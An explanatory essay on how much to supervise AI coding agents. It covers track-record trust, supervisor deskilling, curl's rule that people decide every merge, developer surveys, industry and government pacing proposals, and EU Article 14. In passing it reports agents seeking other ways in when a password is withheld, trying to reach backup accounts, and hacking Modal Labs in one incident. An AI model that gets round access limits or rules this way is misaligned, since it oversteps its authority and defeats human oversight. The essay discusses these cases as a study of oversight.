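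Two hours of reasonable behaviour is some evidence that an agent can be trusted, but not much. If Altman watched 50 actions and saw no bad ones, the agent's true rate of bad actions could still have been as high as 6%. The experience also made him worry that, because agents are so useful and fail so rarely, people will gradually give them full access and hope for the best, even though a failure might be catastrophic. He expects that security gaps or alignment problems could then go unnoticed for weeks or months.

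People who benefit from a freedom are badly placed to withdraw it, because they feel the inconvenience at once and may never see the harm they avoided. California could restrict Waymo partly because the regulator doesn't earn money from the rides. A company can get some of that independence by deciding in advance when permissions end. The engineer might set the agent's permission to release queries to expire after 90 days, any change of model, or a second failure. The permission then ends unless she renews it, and the safeguard is stronger if someone else has to approve the renewal.

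Expiry dates don't address the other half of Altman's worry, that the worst failures are too rare to show up in anyone's record. This is a good reason not to rely on track records alone. No small company will ever see 60,000 clean tasks on one model, and most will go years without a disaster whether they are careful or not.

A vendor sees far more tasks than any one customer. If its agents do a million tasks a day, it collects records of 60,000 in about an hour and a half. But those tasks involve other customers' databases, and the vendor learns of a failure only if a customer reports it or it shows up in the logs. A large pooled record is therefore good evidence that the agent rarely does something terrible, but weaker evidence of how it will handle one company's unusual backup system.

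Near misses are also evidence. If the agent tries to open the backup account ten times in 1,000 jobs and the login stops it each time, the engineer should count those attempts as failures when deciding whether to give it that login, even though they did no harm. Trust shouldn't decide how she handles the rest of the risk. If a single mistake on a job could close the shop, she should keep the agent off that job or make the damage recoverable, however good its record on other jobs.

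### Supervisors who lose the skill to judge

Gradually giving an agent more freedom relies on the supervisor remaining a good judge throughout. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that supervising agents makes people worse at supervising them. They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less its operator practises, so she is least ready to step in when she has to.

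A developer who no longer writes the code may have fewer reasons to look for evidence or consider alternatives, and may gradually lose track of how the system works. To keep up, she may take shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan exactly or that code which passes its tests is correct. Her approvals would then be weaker evidence that the work is good. If the vendor trains its models on those approvals, it would reward whatever tired people accept, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Hedwig could create a small version of this loop inside one project.

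In their position paper, Mitchell and colleagues draw on studies of medicine, essay writing and older kinds of automation rather than an experiment of their own. None of the work they describe follows the same people through years of supervising agents. They respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns a page to evaluate, while an agent asks someone to authorise an action. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt to agents too.

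The best experimental evidence concerns learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 mostly junior programmers two tasks with a code library they had never used. Half had an AI chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which matters here because a supervisor has to recognise when code is wrong and understand why. The group with the assistant finished the tasks about two minutes faster, but that difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

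Quiz scores seemed to depend a good deal on how people used the assistant. The four who handed over all the coding finished fastest and averaged 39%. The seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%. The two who had the assistant write the code and then asked it questions until they understood averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, keener learners may have asked more questions.

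The study tested a chat assistant built on an older model, GPT-4o, and participants took the quiz right after the work. It shows that people can fail to gain a skill, which is different from losing one they already have. The web shop's engineer, who learned databases before agents existed, may keep her judgement for years. The risk is greater for a replacement who has only ever watched an agent do the work.

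Some developers report the opposite. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft about what AI lets them do that they couldn't do before. Nearly 37% described work that had been beyond their reach, and some said they had learned new skills doing it. But people aren't always good judges of what they have learned, and someone can finish an unfamiliar job with an agent's help without being able to check it. Choudhuri concludes that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, which leaves that judgment to people.

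The remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose would make it more reliable to expand an agent's freedom gradually. A supervisor can write down her own view before she sees the agent's, so that its answer doesn't influence hers. She can regularly do some of the work without AI, and a company can stop rewarding people for the volume they approve. The company can also plant known faults in the agent's output and see whether the supervisor finds them. If she finds 8 of 20, her catch rate is about 40%, and she can use that figure in the calculation instead of assuming that she notices everything. If she finds 3 of 20 the next year, she has grounds to take a break, retrain or narrow the agent's freedom, even if its record still looks perfect. Mitchell and colleagues concede that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance and that an employer could misuse the results.

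### What the developers plan

The companies that make agents also say they intend to give them more freedom as trust grows. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI want agents like Codex to earn "the same level of permissions as employees". They placed this in the far future, which they said in a footnote might begin in late 2026. It is now late 2026, and OpenAI's guide still recommends "Ask for approval" for most tasks.

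Employee-level permission is usually less than full access, because few employees can do everything their company's systems allow. A new hire at the web shop, for example, wouldn't get the password to the backups. OpenAI's aim fits well with gradual expansion if it means that agents should gain access by role, as employees do. But it could also mean that a user's agent should have whatever access that user has, which would be full access. Trębacz and colleagues don't say which meaning is intended, but they name some conditions. Both the agents and the models that monitor them should have the robustness and common sense to withstand attacks and lapses of judgement.

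Anthropic made a similar commitment in its January 2026 constitution for Claude, which sets out the character and priorities it wants the model to have. The company said it aims to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases. For now, it wants Claude not to undermine human oversight, largely because people can't yet verify an AI's motives and reasoning well enough. It was much warier of giving AI systems powerful roles that people couldn't later take back.

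That document describes a broader kind of trust than an engineer develops in an agent over 300 database jobs. Anthropic wants to know whether Claude's values are sound in every situation, including when nobody is checking. A record of good work can't show this, because an agent with bad aims might do the same work for as long as it had reason to. Other evidence would be needed, such as tests the model doesn't recognise as tests and methods for examining what happens inside it. Neither company has published a threshold for sufficient evidence, and both earn more when customers hand over more work.

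Vendors also give agents more freedom for all users at once, as Anthropic did when it made its automated reviewer the default. Anthropic had a great deal of pooled evidence for that change, but none from this shop's orders table. The engineer can accept the new default for query rewrites, where her own record supports it, and keep the old setting for changes to the live database until she has checked the agent's work on those changes too.

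## Support for AI together with supervision

"Support for AI" can mean at least three things: using it, wanting it to become more capable, and wanting it to act unsupervised. A person can consistently support AI in the first two senses but not the third. The web shop's engineer, for example, uses an agent every day and looks forward to the next model, but keeps the backups out of the agent's reach.

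People combine these attitudes in different ways. A patient who has never used a chatbot may hope that AI finds a cure. A manager who wants an agent to handle invoices unsupervised may have no interest in better models. Supervision conflicts only with the wish for AI to act unsupervised. When the engineer reads a plan before her agent changes the live shop, she is still using AI, and her review doesn't delay the next model.

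In practice, though, support for AI can lead people to supervise it less. People who use an agent daily get used to it, and Sam Altman abandoned his rule against full access after only two hours. People who want AI to advance may also resent anything that slows its use. This section therefore looks at how much supervision AI enthusiasts keep.

### People decide what goes into curl

Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, an open-source data transfer program that many devices and apps rely on. In his June 2026 post *A human in control*, he takes a position between people who let agents merge changes into a project's shared code without anyone reading them and people who reject anything associated with AI. AI may help write and review changes to curl, but people decide on every merge.

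Stenberg values AI reviewers because they find faults that people miss. After people have run out of objections to a fairly complicated change, an AI reviewer can often point out another problem or two. Some of these comments are wrong and easy to dismiss, but most are worth acting on. He still considers human reviews much better overall, because people catch other things and keep a change in line with the program's design.

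In Anthropic's experiment, by contrast, people added almost nothing to an automated reviewer. But those people were hired testers judging single commands in somebody else's code, while curl's reviewers read changes to a program they know well and can question whoever wrote them. A second reviewer is useful when it misses different faults from the first. If a change has ten faults, and people find six and the AI finds two of the other four, together they catch eight. If the AI found only faults that people had already found, the total would stay at six. Stenberg has less reason to exaggerate the benefit because he doesn't sell a coding agent, but he gives no counts, so his account can't show how large it is.

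His other reasons would hold even if AI reviewers became better than people at finding faults. He wants to know how curl works because that helps him debug it, support its users and make better design decisions. Writing the first version of some code is also a small part of the job when a team then maintains it for decades. These reasons would weaken only if agents could also maintain the whole program for years, and nobody has had agents long enough to know whether they can.

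Under curl's rule, the project can't merge changes faster than people can judge them. A team that cares more about polish than about new features can accept this more easily than a start-up can. The rule also covers only what enters the shared code, so it wouldn't stop an agent with full access to a contributor's laptop from deleting her files, even if the change she submitted was flawless.

### Developers who like agents and keep control

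One project leader's view might be unusual. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, studied 112 developers with at least three years of professional experience. Between August and October 2025, they watched 13 of them work with agents for 45 minutes each and surveyed the other 99. The title refers to "vibe coding", which means trusting the AI without carefully reviewing its code.

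The survey respondents gave an average of 5.1 out of 6 when asked how much they enjoyed working with agents compared with working without them. They also said they had to change the agent's code about half the time, and 50 of the 99 mentioned setting the requirements and overall design themselves.

All 13 observed developers kept some control over the agent. Nine read every change it made. Three were working outside their own field and didn't necessarily read the code, but they watched the agent's decisions and tested the results, and two of them refused to let it install extra software. The last wrote the code himself and had the agent explain an unfamiliar program. Two developers had plans of more than 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at once.

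Huang and colleagues also counted how many survey responses described agents as suitable or unsuitable for particular kinds of work.

| Kind of work | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Small or simple tasks | 33 | 1 |
| Following a well-defined plan | 28 | 2 |
| Writing tests | 19 | 2 |
| High-level planning and design | 13 | 23 |
| Complex tasks | 3 | 16 |
| Business logic or specialist knowledge | 2 | 15 |
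| High-stakes or privacy-sensitive tasks | 0 | 8 |
| Replacing human expertise or decisions | 0 | 12 |

No respondent described agents as suitable for completely autonomous work. The questions were open-ended, however, so not mentioning full autonomy doesn't necessarily mean rejecting it. The researchers found respondents through AI-related projects on GitHub, and only 6% of the people they emailed replied. Although a sample of enthusiasts would be a flaw for most purposes, it helps here because enthusiasts are the people most likely to let agents work unsupervised.

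The agents in the study are now more than a year old, and Huang and colleagues accept that newer ones may need less line-by-line reading. Planning and reviewing also differ from approving commands, and by June 2026 many Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. Enthusiasm for agents therefore seems compatible with directing and reviewing them, but much less with approving their steps.

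Supervised use can also increase output. Huang and colleagues cite an analysis of 24 software companies that merged 39% more changes after adopting coding agents, relative to eight companies that didn't use the same tool, with no measurable change in how often they reversed a merge. They also cite a trial from early 2025 in which 16 experienced open-source maintainers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Agents have improved a lot since that trial, but it shows that people can enjoy a tool without gaining from it.

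The general public also seems to want both progress in AI and limits on it. In a spring 2025 survey of US adults by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred to develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. But the question was about government rules, and people who want those may have no opinion on whether an agent should ask before changing a database.

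### The same combination in politics

Many people who build or govern the most advanced AI say they want its benefits and want people to stay in control, but they mean different things by control. Some want to slow the development of new models, and others want to limit what a finished model may do. These measures are independent, so a model that took years to develop could still run with full access rather than in a sandbox.

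In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including some senior executives, signed a statement about the first kind of control, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They asked the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Automated AI development means AI systems building better AI systems. The signatories wanted the means to slow this down if necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

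OpenAI, as a company, backed the lab employees who signed the open letter. In a statement in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it said that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. A week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, in which its agents also hacked Modal Labs. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, and he later said that society might need time to "harden" against new capabilities.

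Anthropic's chief executive made more specific proposals in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside AI companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the most advanced models. The speed limit might require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would in effect restrict which work an agent may do. During the wait, the new model could presumably fix a web shop's queries but not do research on its successor.

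Amodei opposes a general pause, which he calls infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He wants AI to advance, but at a speed that leaves time to check it.

In September, Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct for its AI models. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, describes it as an attempt to keep people in meaningful control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called it a constitution of sorts for the company's future models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). THE Journal reported that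 month that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than get around a rule. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*, notes that a model also may not hide its reasoning.

The ranking would affect ordinary work. An agent that puts finishing a task first has a reason to look for another way in when someone withholds a password, and Eric Brandwine described agents at Amazon doing that. An agent that followed Microsoft's draft would instead report that it couldn't finish. But Microsoft hadn't used the draft in training when it published it, so nobody knows yet how well its models will follow it. A revised version is meant to guide development from 2027.

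In October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should treat every advanced model as an insider risk rather than rely on it to follow its code (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*). His concern is that any capable insider with access to important systems can make a mistake or fall under an attacker's control, not that the models are malicious. Companies already give powerful employees an identity, limit their privileges and log what they do, and he wants the same controls on AI, kept outside the model. He called transparent reasoning "non-negotiable" but insufficient, because nobody knows how to make a model's account of itself reliably faithful. The same problem makes it hard to check whether models follow Microsoft's own rule against hidden reasoning.

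Nadella's seven principles are the most relevant to a small company. An important outcome should not depend on a single model, and no model should check its own work. Every meaningful action should leave a record that people can read and nobody can alter. Companies should keep testing their whole systems, decide for themselves what a model may access, and run audits that don't depend on the model under review. They should be able to stop a model mid-task and should tell the people affected when something fails.

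The emergency brake takes more preparation than it seems to, because it is safe only if the job can stop cleanly. Suppose the web shop's agent is moving orders from an old table to a new one in batches, and the engineer stops it halfway. Each table now holds some of the orders, and customers may not see either set properly. The shop could prevent this by, for instance, using the old table until every order has arrived in the new one.

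On November 30, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to his office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he fears that AI may soon begin improving itself without human direction. He wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

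Taken literally, "always in control" could require anything from having an off-switch to approving every command. For the web shop, the proposals differ much more than their similar wording suggests.

| Proposal | AI it concerns | What would change for the web shop's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | AI that builds better AI | Nothing directly |
| Amodei's legislation | The most advanced models | Its next model might arrive later, after more outside testing |
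| Microsoft's draft code | Microsoft's own future models | If it ran on one, it should stop and report when a rule blocks it |
| Nadella's principles | Any advanced model a company uses | It would have narrow access, a log it can't alter, an independent check and an off-switch |
| Burnham's compact | AI in general, above all AI that improves itself | Nothing until governments turn the principles into rules |

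None of the five would make the engineer approve every command. Nadella's comparison suggests the engineer shouldn't have to, since companies limit and record what a senior employee does without approving each step.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use.

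The supervisor must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. She must also be able to ignore, override or reverse that output, decide not to use the system at all, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. The article requires something like an approval prompt only for certain systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

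An AI system counts as high-risk in two main ways. It can be a safety part of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device or a lift. Or it can serve one of the sensitive purposes the Act lists, including hiring, credit scoring, school admissions, policing and the safe running of electricity or water supplies. Even then, some systems that do only narrow, preparatory tasks are exempt.

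An ordinary coding agent is on neither list, so Article 14 doesn't govern how the web shop's engineer uses one to speed up her database. The purpose matters more than the technology, so asking the same agent to rank applicants for a warehouse job would be a high-risk use. If a company has an agent write the code for a hiring system, that system has to meet the requirements even though the coding agent doesn't have to.

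The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the date for most of these rules. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2, 2027 for the listed purposes and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay would give companies longer to prepare, but it wouldn't extend the law to coding agents.

Article 14 mostly governs how makers design a system, and it sets no minimum share of errors that a supervisor has to catch. A maker could therefore argue that it complied even if the supervisor approves everything and never presses a working stop button. But the maker also has to enable the supervisor to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, and a stream of hundreds of routine prompts reduces that awareness. Article 26 separately requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with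 the necessary competence, training and authority. An employer that knows its supervisor approves everything, and does not intervene, would have a hard time calling the oversight effective.

### Who gains from the rules

The political proposals have met plenty of resistance. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry gets rules that serve its own interests instead of the public's (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan got a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

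The suspicion is reasonable. An audit that costs several million dollars is a small expense for Anthropic but could ruin a start-up. Limiting everybody's pace could also preserve the existing ranking. Karpf (2026) pointed out in September, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for slowing it down.

Some details of the plan don't fit the charge well. Rules for the most advanced models would not apply to most start-ups until they caught up. Requiring a wait before a much stronger model is allowed to help build the next one would hurt the leading company most, because its rivals could use the time to close the gap. Altman and Elon Musk also responded favourably to Amodei's September proposal, which they had little reason to do if it mainly helped Anthropic to beat them. But large companies can still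 share an interest in keeping newcomers out, so their support doesn't disprove the charge. Karpf accepts that unregulated competition is dangerous, but asks whether the industry should be writing its own rules. An independent regulator could require the wait and the audits without letting Anthropic decide what counts as passing.

None of this is much of an objection to supervising agents at work. Vendors mostly have a commercial interest in less supervision there, since they sell more when agents do more without stopping, and Anthropic has argued against rules that would require approval of every action. Precautions such as moving a web shop's backups to a separate account also don't help any company capture a market.

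### Losing to someone less careful

A company or country that slows down may lose to one that doesn't. Axios calls the AI companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma, a problem in game theory where each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose two labs each choose whether to pace their work or race, and the numbers are ratings of the outcome for the first lab.

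| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| First lab paces | 3 | 1 |
| First lab races | 4 | 2 |

Each lab scores one point more by racing, whatever the other does. So both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both paced. A lab that slows down alone gets 1, which is why appeals to conscience rarely work.

An enforceable agreement changes the result. If an inspector would catch a racing lab with probability q and impose a penalty F, racing stops paying when

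q × F > 1

With a penalty of 4 points, the inspector needs to catch racing labs more than a quarter of the time to deter racing. If nobody can detect racing, no penalty is large enough. The employees' request for tools before any slowdown therefore makes sense, because others have little reason to trust a promise to pace until they can check it.

Nobody can reliably punish China or the United States the way a government can punish a company within its borders. Amodei wants America to coordinate with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls, which limit China's access to advanced chips. He presumably hopes a lead will let America slow down without being overtaken. It is doubtful that China would cooperate with a country trying to hold it back, though the two have set up a hotline for reporting incidents. The fear of losing is therefore a serious reason to doubt that one country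 can safely slow down alone for long.

Competition pushes companies to drop slow checks, but it is a much weaker reason to give an agent full access at work, because a rival gains nothing when a company's agent can't delete the backups.

### Warning of a danger while racing towards it

On November 18, the Center for AI Safety published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signatories accuse the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also point to Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, from both safety researchers and people who want AI to develop faster.

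Amodei argues that a leading company can pull others towards safer practices, a theory he calls the Race to the Top. When a particular practice draws someone to join Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take much more interest in it. He admits that the strategy works better when the company is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

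Whether Anthropic reduces the danger depends on which effect is larger, and nobody has measured either. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, but he is describing his own record. It is also easier to see rivals copy a safety practice than to see them speed up because of Anthropic, since no one can observe how fast they would have moved without it. Amodei's account shows that someone can sincerely want both progress and caution, but not that his company has the balance right.

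Even if the critics are correct, their argument supports more supervision. A company racing towards something it considers dangerous needs outsiders who can check it and, if necessary, stop it. Anthropic has let independent evaluators work inside the company, which is a start, but this access does not by itself give them the power to stop it. Customers also have good reason to set their own limits, rather than trust a vendor's defaults, if the vendor's behaviour conflicts with its warnings.

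### The supervisor who takes the blame

Some sceptics think that human control at work is mostly for show. In their view, the machine does the work, and the company puts a person next to it to be officially responsible when something breaks. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, and the supervisor absorbs the blame to protect the company and its technology.

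The evidence on approval prompts supports this. If an employer gave its staff a stream of prompts like the one Anthropic's testers saw, most of them would probably miss a dangerous command, and the employer could then use the log to show who had approved it. Such supervision may be worse than none, because other people become less careful once someone has approved an action.

Stenberg also takes responsibility for work he didn't do himself, but he doesn't look like a scapegoat. He and his colleagues can read a change for as long as they need, ask its author to explain it, reject it without giving up their jobs, and let other changes wait. The supervisor who gets forty prompts an afternoon has the same formal power to refuse, but none of the conditions she needs to use it well.

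An employer can tell which kind of supervisor it has by what happens when she says no. Suppose the engineer refuses to release a change she doesn't understand. If the owner accepts a day's delay, she is in charge of the release. If the owner tells her to approve it because the agent is usually right, the owner has made the decision, and the log should name the owner as the approver.
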